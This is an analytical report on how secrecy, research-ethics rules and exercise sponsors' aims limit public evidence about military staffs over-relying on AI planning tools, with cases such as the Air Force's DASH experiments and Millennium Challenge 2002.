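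The military also keeps information of different classification levels on separate networks. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on generative AI, compared the internet to the wild, the military's networks to a zoo and the secure compartments inside them to cages, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans*. A log from a secure compartment normally stays there until somebody reviews it, even if most of its lines are harmless.

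The executive order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that the separate items do not. For example, an engineer might ask a chatbot about a bridge, a supply officer about a road, and a planner about moonrise on Thursday. Anyone who read all three questions could guess where and when the division will cross the river. A content log stores such questions and their times in one searchable file, so officials may have grounds to classify the file even if they would release any single line.

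### Prompts, answers and counts

The Pentagon can announce that GenAI.mil has received 57 million prompts because the total doesn't reveal what anyone asked. A single prompt, such as "Which bridges can carry our tanks on Thursday night?", can reveal a plan. The answer may draw on an informant's report, and the list of retrieved documents may identify that report. If the answer is wrong, an enemy who sees the log can also learn what kind of question the tool handles badly.

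Even prompt counts can be sensitive, since a sudden rise in prompts from one headquarters at three in the morning might suggest an operation. Officials can round a count or delay its release, but someone has to read the text of the prompts before releasing it. At two minutes each, 5,000 prompts would take one reviewer about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, not including time to discuss the difficult ones.

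Classification also spreads through copying. Under the executive order, people who extract or summarise classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. If a model summarises a Secret passage, a planner's warning order that includes the summary is also Secret, and so is an observer's coding sheet that quotes it. An observer who writes only "output wrong, used unchanged" might avoid creating another Secret document. Keeping codes and quotations on separate sheets would therefore help.

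### Allied data

In a coalition exercise, some of the information belongs to other governments. The executive order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, and it requires US agencies to protect such information at least as well as the government that supplied it would. If a US division's AI tool estimates a British brigade's movement times from British vehicle data, the Americans would normally need British agreement to publish the episode, even though the tool and the log are American. NATO also expects the originator of a document to agree before anyone releases it outside the alliance. A study with data from five countries may have to wait for the slowest country to decide, and a single refusal can remove an episode from the study.

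Some restrictions apply during the exercise. Foreign nationals may not read US documents marked NOFORN, so a British observer might see a figure from an American AI tool in a British order without seeing the tool's source documents. Each country's observers could code their own half of the episode under a shared episode number and exchange only the codes. The combined record would show that an American output was wrong and that a British officer used it, without either country handing over the text. However, neither team could check the other's coding.

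### Four of five wrong movement estimates

An observer at a Secret-level exercise might find that the night shift accepted four of five wrong movement estimates, while the day shift, using the same tool, accepted only one of six.

The observer first marks which paragraphs of the report are classified. A security officer then checks the finding against the programme's classification guide, which lists which facts about a system are classified and at what level. If the guide lists the tool's weaknesses as Secret, a finding about them is Secret too, even if it sounds harmless. Allies may have a say if their data went into the estimates.

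A version for the public then goes through pre-publication review, which the Pentagon runs through its Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. Reviewers look for classified and controlled information, and they also check for conflicts with department policy. They can clear the text, ask for changes or refuse. The wording might change like this:

| Version | Wording | What a reader can infer |
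|---|---|---|
| Observer's record (Secret) | "The night shift accepted four of five wrong movement estimates" | Over-reliance was 80% on one task and one shift, from five cases |
| Restricted report (CUI) | "One shift accepted most of the wrong estimates it received" | Over-reliance was above 50% |
| Article after security review | "Staff sometimes accepted incorrect AI outputs" | Over-reliance was above zero |
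| Article after policy review | "Staff should verify AI outputs, especially when tired" | Nothing certain, since anyone could write this without seeing an exercise |

Reviewers could defend each deletion. An adversary could infer when to attack from "night shift", what to falsify from "movement estimates", and how often that would work from "four of five". A more relaxed reviewer might release the original sentence if it named no unit or tool, and the executive order's rule about doubt would support that decision.

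The original finding of 80% also comes from only five cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. If reviewers released the percentage but withheld the number of cases, readers would probably trust it too much.

Readers can sometimes recover a number that reviewers removed. If the sponsor publishes a combined figure of 5 out of 11 and a conference paper later gives the day shift's 1 out of 6, anyone can subtract to get the night shift's 4 out of 5. Whoever reviews the paper can prevent this only if they know about the earlier release.

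A cleared researcher who must submit a document for pre-publication review under a nondisclosure agreement has to use the review office's own appeal process to contest a deletion. The executive order lets people with authorised access challenge a classification and get an impartial review, but this right does not cover documents that they must submit under such an agreement.

The full finding might still reach the Joint Lessons Learned Information System. Its users generally need a government identity card or a sponsored account, and the right clearance to read classified entries. A planner in another division could therefore learn from the night shift's mistakes, while a university researcher would not know the entry existed. The researcher could file a freedom of information request, but even after receiving it, officials may classify previously undisclosed information if they do so document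 by document and with a senior official involved.

Insiders also have trouble getting wargame data. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes scattered stores of data, restricted access between organisations, and results that nobody records or shares. It doesn't estimate how many results go unrecorded or unshared. ARI wants the Pentagon to set up a new centre to fix these problems.

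### When watching a staff counts as research

The main US rule on human subjects, part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The Pentagon adds requirements in Instruction 3216.02, issued in April 2020. The current version includes a second set of changes, made in July 2025, according to the Department of War's *DoW Instructions*.

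Michigan State University's *U.S. Department of Defense*, a guide for the university's own researchers, summarises the amended instruction. The Pentagon does not count operational testing as human-subjects research, as defined by statute. It also excludes evaluations designed solely to assess a defence programme, if only the officials who run or oversee the programme will use the results. The purpose of an observer's notes therefore matters more than their content:

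| Activity | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coach takes notes for an after-action review | Not research | The aim is to train one unit |
| An Army office assesses an AI tool for its programme managers | Not human-subjects research | Only the responsible officials will use the results |
| A researcher compares how three staffs check AI outputs, for publication | Research | The aim is general knowledge |
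| A researcher later analyses existing logs without recording identities | Research, often exempt | The regulation exempts some reuse of records |
| A staff college compares two ways of teaching planning with AI | Research, often exempt | The regulation exempts normal educational practice |

The exemption for teaching may be one reason why so much open evidence comes from staff colleges, though easier access probably matters as well.

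An observer who only watches might not be studying human subjects, because the regulation's definition requires an intervention, an interaction or identifiable private information. People in an exercise expect trainers to watch them, so what they do may not count as private. But asking a planner where a load limit came from is an interaction. Many interviews are exempt if the notes do not identify the person or if disclosure could not harm the person's reputation or career. Keeping notes anonymous is difficult on a small staff, because "the engineer officer" may describe only one person. The regulation also exempts some observation of public behaviour, but a guarded command post is unlikely to count as public.

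When the Pentagon conducts a study, only designated federal officials may decide whether it is human-subjects research. The regulation also lets each agency exclude authorised operational activities in support of defence from the definition of research, which gives commands some room for interpretation.

A sponsor in a hurry may want to call a study a programme evaluation, because that avoids consent forms and a review board, the committee that approves research on people. But that label is harder to justify if the researchers plan to publish for outsiders. Researchers who might want to publish should apply to the board before the exercise, because it will be hard to find, say, sixty officers and ask for their consent once they have gone home.

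The instruction applies whatever the study's classification, and classified human-subjects research needs an additional review within the Pentagon. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) goes further, with a new section on AI and a review of scientific merit even for exempt studies. Questionnaires typically need separate Pentagon approval, and those covering several services need more review, so a survey comparing how much Army and Marine staffs trust the same tool would take extra work.

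### Consent after the commander has agreed

A researcher needs the commander's approval to study a staff, but the commander cannot consent on the staff's behalf. According to Michigan State University, supervisors may not influence subordinates' decisions to take part and must stay out of recruitment and consent sessions. Duke University Health System's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) applies the ban on influence only to studies with more than minimal risk, but it too keeps the chain of command out of recruitment sessions. For riskier studies that recruit in groups, an independent ombudsperson must attend and check that the researchers explain that taking part is voluntary.

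The consent form must tell officers that Pentagon representatives may review the research records and, where relevant, warn them that they could lose their security clearance. A captain who has typed a Secret figure into an unclassified chatbot would have good reason to refuse to take part. If careless users refuse more often than careful ones, the study will underestimate mistakes.

Even a few refusals can make many traces incomplete. If four people handle each AI output on its way to the published order and 10% of the staff refuse consent, all four will have consented for only about 66% of outputs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming refusals are spread evenly. The researcher should report how many traces were lost.

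Planting errors in an exercise appears to trigger stricter consent rules than observation alone does. According to Duke University Health System, people become "experimental subjects" when researchers intervene or interact with them, including by manipulating their environment, mainly to obtain data on the effect. Giving planners a false load limit to see whether they copy it appears to meet this definition. A review board can waive consent if the research doesn't involve experimental subjects, but otherwise a waiver requires a higher authority and is limited to work on medical products.

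For low-risk studies, the review board can still simplify other parts of the consent process. Researchers could tell the staff beforehand that some documents will contain errors without saying which ones, but the warning might make people check more than usual. Exercise control could instead plant the errors for training and a researcher could study the records later, though the board would probably want to know who had proposed the errors.

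### Open exercises and cleared researchers

Researchers can get around secrecy by studying unclassified exercises. The brigade at Fort Polk used unclassified tools on a good connection, and Air Force trials of AI have used unclassified data. Researchers can publish the prompts from such events and let others check the coding. But stand-in data may be tidier than real intelligence, and a reliable network lets staff look things up in ways they can't when a headquarters' communications are jammed.

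Invented scenarios also limit what the data can show. The US Army already trains against imaginary countries, which keeps real war plans out of the logs. But a language model will have been trained on much more text about real rivers and armies than about imaginary ones, so its error rate may differ in an exercise. Officers may also check its figures less carefully when no real operation depends on them. Some findings may remain secret anyway, because the logs can still reveal a real tool's weaknesses.

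The other way is to use researchers with security clearances, who can see the real work but say less about it. The War College's secret-level game produced a list of the tool's faults but no count of them. A larger example is GIDE 9, a Pentagon experiment held in early 2024 with several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Breaking Defense reports that one team of staff officers planned supply movements with generative AI while another used the usual process, and that the assessors did not know which team had produced which plan.

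This design was better than that of most open studies. A week after the exercise, its director, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, said publicly that AI was proving "to have a lot of value" for certain uses, but the report of his remarks gives no scores or error counts. The team was still working through the feedback, so secrecy may not be the reason these figures are missing.

Tiered reports are meant to combine the advantages of both approaches. The executive order already requires officials to put small amounts of classified material in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A public version could contain the protocol, definitions and overall results. A CUI version could add tasks and shifts, and a Secret version could also include the prompts. Writers would have to keep the three versions consistent, and public readers would have to trust that the lower tiers fairly represent the top one.

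Summary rates are easier to release because they can combine several units or shifts. In the invented exercise, the combined over-reliance rate would be 5 out of 11, or 45%. A commander could not tell from it that the night shift's rate was 80% and the day shift's was 17%, or which shift needed help. Pooling also makes it harder to see whether a rate changed because of the people or because of a new model.

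### Thinner evidence or biased evidence

If officials withheld cases at random, secrecy would reduce the amount of evidence without biasing it. If a staff received 40 wrong outputs and used 16, its over-reliance rate was 40%. A random half of those cases would contain about 8 used outputs out of 20, so the estimated rate would still be about 40%, but less certain.

Officials are unlikely to choose at random which errors to release, because an error that staff missed is more useful to an enemy than one they caught. If officials released all 24 caught errors but withheld 12 of the 16 missed ones, the public would calculate a miss rate of 14% (4 of 28) instead of 40% (16 of 40). The ban on withholding information to avoid embarrassment does not prevent this, because a miss can be embarrassing and also reveal a real vulnerability.

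Some pressures make over-reliance look more common than it is. Officials may also classify an impressive capability, which could keep a staff that used AI unusually well out of the public record. Journalists look for problems, and the NGC2 memo attracted attention because it described a very high risk. On balance, though, official releases probably understate how common over-reliance is.

Secrecy also skews the open evidence towards drafting orders and student planning, because intelligence and targeting happen largely on secret networks. ARI reports that classified wargames still rely on paper and other analogue methods, which would mean that some of the missing records were never made. For records that do exist, if officials cannot set an earlier declassification date, the executive order generally requires them to choose ten years. They can extend that to 25 years, by which time nobody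 will be using the models in question.

The selective figures would be much more informative if officials also published the number of wrong outputs they withheld. If that number were 12, readers would know that the staff had received 40 wrong outputs in all and used between 4 and 16 of them, which puts the over-reliance rate between 10% and 40%. That range is wide, but readers would know not to take 14% as the answer.

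## How exercise sponsors' goals shape the published findings

Security rules account for only some of what the public never sees. The sponsor of an exercise (the command, office or programme that pays for it or sets its aims) also influences what people look for and what they later announce. A sponsor that wants to know whether an AI tool saves time will probably find out, but it may learn nothing about how many bad plans the staff accepted.

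### Four points where a sponsor's aims act

Suppose a command has licensed an AI planning tool and pays for a week-long exercise in which a division staff uses it. The command's aims can affect the public record at four points:

| Point | A reasonable choice | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise's objectives | "Show how the tool can shorten planning" | Whether the staff would have planned better without it |
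| What observers measure | Time from receiving an order to finishing a first draft | Time spent checking, and errors that nobody caught |
| What the report contains | Faults that the vendor still has to fix | Faults that the vendor fixed overnight, and what the staff did with the bad outputs |
| What the sponsor releases | "Planning time fell by 40%" | The remaining faults, and exercises in which planning time did not fall |

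All of these choices are defensible. A vendor needs a list of unresolved faults more than a record of past fixes, and a press officer limited to 400 words will lead with the largest number.

Deliberate suppression means withholding a finding because it is unwelcome. To show that it happened, one needs evidence of the decision, such as an order to rewrite a report. Ordinary selection can happen when several people with sensible aims each leave something out. Either could explain a missing error count, so the omission alone does not show that anyone hid anything.

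Readers get the same one-sided record whether a finding was suppressed or never measured. Whoever suppressed a finding may still have it, and an inspector or a freedom of information request could bring it out. But neither can produce an error count if observers timed the orders but didn't count the errors.

### Ten exercises, five published results

Selective release can mislead even when every published result is accurate. Suppose ten exercises test the same tool and five of them favour it. If sponsors release four of the five favourable results and one of the five unfavourable ones, 80% of the published results favour a tool that did well in only half the exercises.

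In this example, a favourable result is four times as likely to be published as an unfavourable one, so publication multiplies the odds in the tool's favour by four. If the tool had done well in half of the exercises, four out of five published results would favour it. If it had done well in only two exercises out of ten, half of the published results would still favour it.

The release rates are invented, and the real ones for military AI exercises are unknown. Readers who know how many exercises took place can still work out a range for the share of favourable results. If five of ten exercises published results and four of those were favourable, the true share lies between 40%, if none of the unpublished results were favourable, and 90%, if all of them were. Armed forces often announce exercises beforehand, so a researcher could list those that planned to use AI and check a year later which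 had produced a public result.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over an exercise's aims and its record predates language models. It concerns Millennium Challenge, an experiment that US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly with better information and coordination. More than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red, against the American side, Blue.

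Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), quotes the experiment's analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. The definition did not include abandoning it. Red struck first and hit much of the Blue fleet, but exercise control recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the controllers based this count on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". From 29 July the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's staff, and the controllers scripted more and more of the fighting. When Blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender.

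General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, replied at a Pentagon briefing (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002) that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait for simulated chemical weapons to disperse. The live ships had to use approved lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put it much closer to Red's missiles than the Navy would normally sail. The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

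These are good reasons to doubt that the fleet's loss predicted a real battle. They do not strengthen the later results, because a victory that controllers arranged is poor evidence for the concept behind it. Kernan denied that the command had decided the outcome in advance, but according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own after-action review that it had constrained Red's free play so that Blue would eventually win.

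A smaller incident in Van Riper's report is more relevant to judging software. Blue's commander cited a planned raid as evidence that a new database on the enemy helped with planning. Van Riper reports that the information for the raid had come directly from a cell in exercise control, and that people later worked backwards to link the raid to the database. Researchers studying AI use could make the same mistake by crediting a tool with a plan that the staff had got from a colleague.

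The Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the Pentagon, found that when the command presented its results, it did not separate what happened from interpretations and opinions, and gave too much weight to ideas because of their "conceptual potential". The board based these criticisms on short presentations and did not examine the experiment's design.

Van Riper had complained to the press, but his detailed report was classified Secret. Kernan said in 2002 that he would not release anything before briefing the defence secretary. A researcher requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it after eleven years and reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024). A slow declassification system could account for the delay, so it does not prove suppression.

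### DASH 2 in two versions

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of short experiments in which software teams build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. DASH 2, the second experiment, took place in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without AI, then spent two weeks building tools to help the crews choose a weapon for each target. The organisers compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

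That September, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that led the experiment, told reporters that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human crew took about 16 minutes to generate three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the software's rate at 400 times the crew's.

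Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for the cloudy sky. Such an error is easy to miss because the weapon would suit the target in clear weather.

The Air Force had published its own account a few days earlier, on 19 September, according to Nellis Air Force Base. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced, and accuracy "on par with human performance". One colonel told Henley that the experiment had proved human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

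Claude's remark and the official account can both be true. If the crews' plans and the software's both worked 70% of the time, the software matched the crews but still produced many plans that would fail. Henley gives no accuracy figure for the crews, and gives one for the software only when describing a possible improvement. One adjustment to an algorithm, Henley writes, "would have raised" the validity of the software's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A hurried reader could easily remember the 90%, which the software did not achieve.

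The figures for quantity are also hard to reconcile. Claude's figures of ten plans against three give a ratio of about 3 to 1, while Henley reports 30 to 1. Henley also writes that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A crew that makes three plans in 16 minutes would make about 11 in an hour, so each vendor's ratio to the crew would be over 500 to 1. The counts probably cover different tasks or different kinds of output, but the published accounts include no explanation of how they differ.

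More options are useful only if someone can sort them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. One person spending ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, about three times as long as the crew needed to write its own three plans. Software could do some of the sorting, but then the crew would be relying on that software too.

The DASH 2 press release selected the most encouraging figures. This looks like the usual practice in press releases, since Claude, who belonged to the team responsible for the experiment, volunteered the bad news to several reporters, including one from Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

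### DASH 3 and the best of seven

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, again with seven software teams. Its operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and its problems were broader, such as moving aircraft after an attack on their base or protecting a drifting warship. Colonel John Ohlund says in the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, published the following January, that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human planners'. The planners typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

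Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, acknowledged its limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% figure therefore does not measure how often experienced planners make mistakes in their own jobs.

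The operators also had to work with unclassified substitutes for the weapons data they knew. People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot some of it under pressure, which gave the software a real advantage that would probably matter in a war too.

Ohlund said that the company behind the 97% figure had prepared by normalising all the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute planning time presumably excludes this work. A headquarters that receives a new order at three in the morning may have nobody to do it.

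The Air Force did not name the companies, so a buyer cannot tell whose tool scored 97%, and a later researcher cannot check whether the same tool does as well elsewhere. The published accounts also omit the other six teams' scores. The organisers could have released all seven scores, labelled A to G, without naming the companies.

Reporting only the best score also tends to overstate how good the winning tool is. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, each with an 80% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges graded 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 90% through luck alone. A score based on so few plans is also imprecise. If 97% meant 29 viable plans out of 30, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%. The winning tool may well have been much better than the others, but it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best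 human team, or the average tool with the average team.

DASH 3 also provides little evidence that developers had fixed the cloudy-sky error that Claude described from DASH 2, because its simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers introduced some weather effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, or invented outputs, but a plan can fail even if nothing in it is invented.

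Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If the whole process took three hours, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one would shorten the process by 10%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Reliance in the DASH trials

The published results of both trials lack a measure of reliance, such as the share of the software's unworkable plans that crews accepted. The percentages measure plan quality, and the times measure how quickly software or people produced the plans.

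Suppose a tool gives a crew ten plans in eight seconds, and three of them will not work. A crew that picks at random will choose a bad plan 30% of the time, while a crew that checks the weather, fuel and sensors might do so only 5% of the time. A headline that reports only the number of plans and the time taken would be the same for both crews.

The organisers may have the data needed to work out how often crews chose a bad plan. Henley reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operator performance, workload and teaming during DASH 2. Judges must also have graded at least a sample of the plans to calculate validity. If the records include which plan each crew chose, an analyst could match those choices with the grades.

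The official account of DASH 3 discusses trust, mostly in the participants' words. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that she had begun as a sceptic, that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", and that this had increased her trust. An 80% solution presumably means a plan that still needs work. A study of reliance would need to establish whether the crews found what was missing.

The latest DASH put more emphasis on how the Air Force buys software. Henley (2026) describes software developers and a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew working for two weeks to "validate an agile acquisitions model", a way of buying software quickly. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) lists that validation among the event's results. An experiment can show that the Air Force can buy software this way and still reveal very little about how crews use it.

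### Exercises that build the tool

The 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises show why sponsors find this kind of event valuable. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps used them to develop the Maven Smart System. Companies worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production. The cycles ended in exercises that quickly showed whether a change had worked. Engineers sat beside soldiers, taught them the software and collected complaints. The programme sometimes gave two or more vendors the same task and compared the results. It also hired a separate company, MORSE, to test continuously.

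General Michael Kurilla, the corps commander at the time, judged progress by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets. Army leaders later set a goal of a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This goal is sensible, since dismissing a false target matters as much as striking a real one. But checking whether decisions were good takes far more work than counting them, so a sponsor in a hurry may only count them.

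Scarlet Dragon produced some evidence that soldiers did not accept whatever the software proposed. They sometimes switched off an algorithm when they noticed it had become less accurate, and when changing weather reduced one algorithm's performance, they worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco does not report how many bad outputs the soldiers used before noticing a problem, or whether they ever switched off an algorithm that was still better than working by hand. Probasco deliberately leaves out details of Maven and its use because the military still operates it. The study was also meant to explain a success, which gave Probasco little reason to dwell on failures.

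The Army War College had no comparable way to get faults fixed in Donovan, the tool used in its games. Wilcox and Pfaff write that the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) funded the tool's licence but could not pay the vendor for further development. The college has since looked for other ways to pay for such work, including research agreements with companies and a federal programme for small businesses.

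Funding can therefore affect what researchers record. In Scarlet Dragon, a soldier who reported a fault might see a fix within three months, while a Donovan user could expect to see the same fault again in the next game. After a while, many people would stop writing it down. But Wilcox and Pfaff point out that units stuck with inadequate tools may publish their results to attract a better vendor.

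Sponsors can reasonably answer some criticism of their releases by pointing out that early trials exist to find faults while developers can still fix them cheaply. Claude said that a two-week sprint left no time to build in every check, and that the Air Force would take longer if it did this "for real". If the Air Force had published an error rate for DASH 2, people might have kept quoting it long after developers rewrote the software. Companies might also stay away if they expected an official ranking of their unfinished work. The Defense Science Board similarly argued in 2003 that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything from it.

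But sponsors have to apply this argument to good results as well. If a prototype is too immature for its errors to mean much, its 97% figure does not mean much either. Sponsors could reasonably publish both kinds of figure with the same warning, or hold both back until the tool is closer to use.

Military authors have published critical findings under their own names. Wilcox and Pfaff accuse the Army of paying more attention to "technical pageantry" than to demonstrated performance, and the 101st Airborne captains listed errors in their own brigade's AI drafts. These authors have aims too. Wilcox and Pfaff want the Army to test AI in wargames at its colleges, and a list of faults found in such a wargame helps their case. Their criticisms may be correct, but readers should check them as they would a sponsor's favorable findings.

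### A vendor's 36%

Donovan's maker, Scale AI, is more precise about speed and promises to cut planning time by 36%. The claim appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a Scale AI advertisement on Defense One that offers military staffs an e-book on planning with AI agents. The advertisement also mentions "real-world results" from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI into planning at US headquarters for the Pacific and Europe.

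The advertisement does not explain the method behind the 36% figure. It gives no baseline time, number of staffs or description of the task, and it does not say whether the figure came from Thunderforge. The figure may rest on a careful trial, but it remains a vendor's claim until Scale AI or the Pentagon publishes that trial.

A reported 36% improvement in planning speed is ambiguous. If a plan used to take 100 hours, cutting the time by 36% leaves 64 hours, while working 36% faster leaves about 74. The result also depends on whether checking time is measured. Suppose a staff used to spend 70 hours drafting and 30 checking. With AI, drafting falls to 34 hours, but checking rises to 50 because the staff did not write the text. The total falls by only 16%, but a vendor that assumed checking still took 30 hours could report 36%.

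Scale AI's own policy paper, *Agentic Warfare*, supports this caution. It says that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning speed. It calls for every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without AI agents, using common standards for recording data. This would be a good way to test the 36%. The proposed measures include speed, plan quality and staff performance under pressure. The comparison would be much more useful if it also counted the wrong outputs that staffs accepted.

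### "Ready to scale" and the independent test office

At a press event on 29 July 2026, at the end of Capstone 6, the Army announced that its NGC2 command system was "ready to scale" across the force. According to the U.S. Army release issued two days later, the exercise ended that week. Analysts can hardly have finished reviewing the data from more than 100 assessors before the announcement.

The release credits NGC2 with shortening the time from finding a target to striking it, but gives no figures for that time or for errors. It also doesn't state what result would have shown that the system wasn't ready. The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". A sponsor who believes that will accept weaker evidence than one who fears fielding a faulty system.

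The Army's "ready to scale" decision begins delivery of the system, but it does not show that staffs using the system notice when an AI output is wrong. The decision may still be right, because delivery starts with one corps headquarters and some of its units, companies will keep changing the software, and soldiers stuck with separate older systems also face risks. The release also quotes the division commander's reservations, so the Army did not hide that the system was unfinished.

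An independent tester would have less reason to favour a good result. The Pentagon has one, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether new equipment works before it reaches troops. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law does not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, gives the number of authorised civilian positions:

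| Positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some positions but still has about half as many as before the cuts. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As a result, troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

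Coverage is thinnest for fast-moving programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined route. That route lies outside the office's formal mandate, and GAO raised the question of whether Congress should add it. War on the Rocks reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of advanced AI vendors authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

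Scale AI's policy paper proposes that DOT&E and the Pentagon's AI office set the standards for testing AI in staff work. This would suit an independent office but add to the load on a much smaller staff. Even an independent tester would miss over-reliance on the software, as a sponsor might, if it measured only whether the software worked.

According to CBS News, Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, predicted that about 30 people could not do all its work, especially the legally required annual report. The office did publish DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. Congress also asked for a report, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act becoming law, on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not submitted it by May, according to Military Times (2026).

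## Combining observers, logs and reports in one study

Even a fully staffed independent test office would need more than one kind of record to measure over-reliance, because each kind misses different errors. For example, *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of medication errors in intensive care, cites a finding that direct observation caught 0.95 errors per patient per day, while voluntary reporting caught as few as 0.02. Units' after-action reports resemble voluntary reporting, since people choose what to put in them. Nobody knows how far these reports undercount AI errors, but researchers could find out by comparing them with observers' notes and system logs.

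### One warning order in three records

In the invented bridge example, a planner asks an AI tool for a load limit and gets 70 tonnes instead of 50. Once an analyst has lined up the times, the records of the warning order might look like this:

| Time | System log | Observer's notes | After-action report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:12 | Planner asks for the bridge restrictions | An engineer officer stands behind the planner | |
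| 04:13 | Tool answers "70 tonnes" after opening the corps order but not the engineer annex | Both read the screen, and the engineer nods | The engineer thought the planner was showing him the new software |
| 04:19 | Planner pastes the answer into the draft order | Planner reads the figure aloud; nobody opens the annex | The planner assumed the tool had used the annex, and took the nod as approval |
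| 04:26 | Operations officer opens the draft | He compares the timings with the corps order and skips the bridge paragraph | His checklist covered only timings and boundaries |
| 04:31 | Order goes out | | A tank battalion discovered the real limit at noon |

An analyst with only the log might mistake the six minutes between the answer and the paste for careful checking. The observer's notes rule that out but don't explain the nod. The after-action report does, and it suggests the simple remedy of having an engineer initial every bridge figure.

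Matching the log with the notes requires a common clock. At the start of each shift, an observer can send the tool a marked test request and write down the time shown on their watch. If the watch shows 04:15 when the server records 04:12, the analyst moves that shift's notes back three minutes.

An analyst often can't identify a request by time alone. A section that makes 30 requests an hour makes two, on average, in any four-minute window, so an analyst who accepts any match within two minutes either way will often have several candidates and will need the desk and the subject to choose between them. Leaving doubtful cases unmatched and publishing their number is better than guessing. After-action reports seldom give times to the minute, so the analyst can match them by order number and paragraph.

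### When the records disagree

Recording times can resolve some disagreements between sources. For example, the captains' account of Fort Polk for the Modern War Institute and their commander's remarks to reporters gave different times for a warning order. A log of when orders arrived and went out would probably explain the difference.

For other disagreements, researchers can decide beforehand which record to trust on each question. The log is the best evidence of wording and of when events happened in the software. Observers' notes are the best evidence of what people did in the room. The officers are the best source for their own reasons, although they may make them sound neater than they were. None of these records shows whether the output was right.

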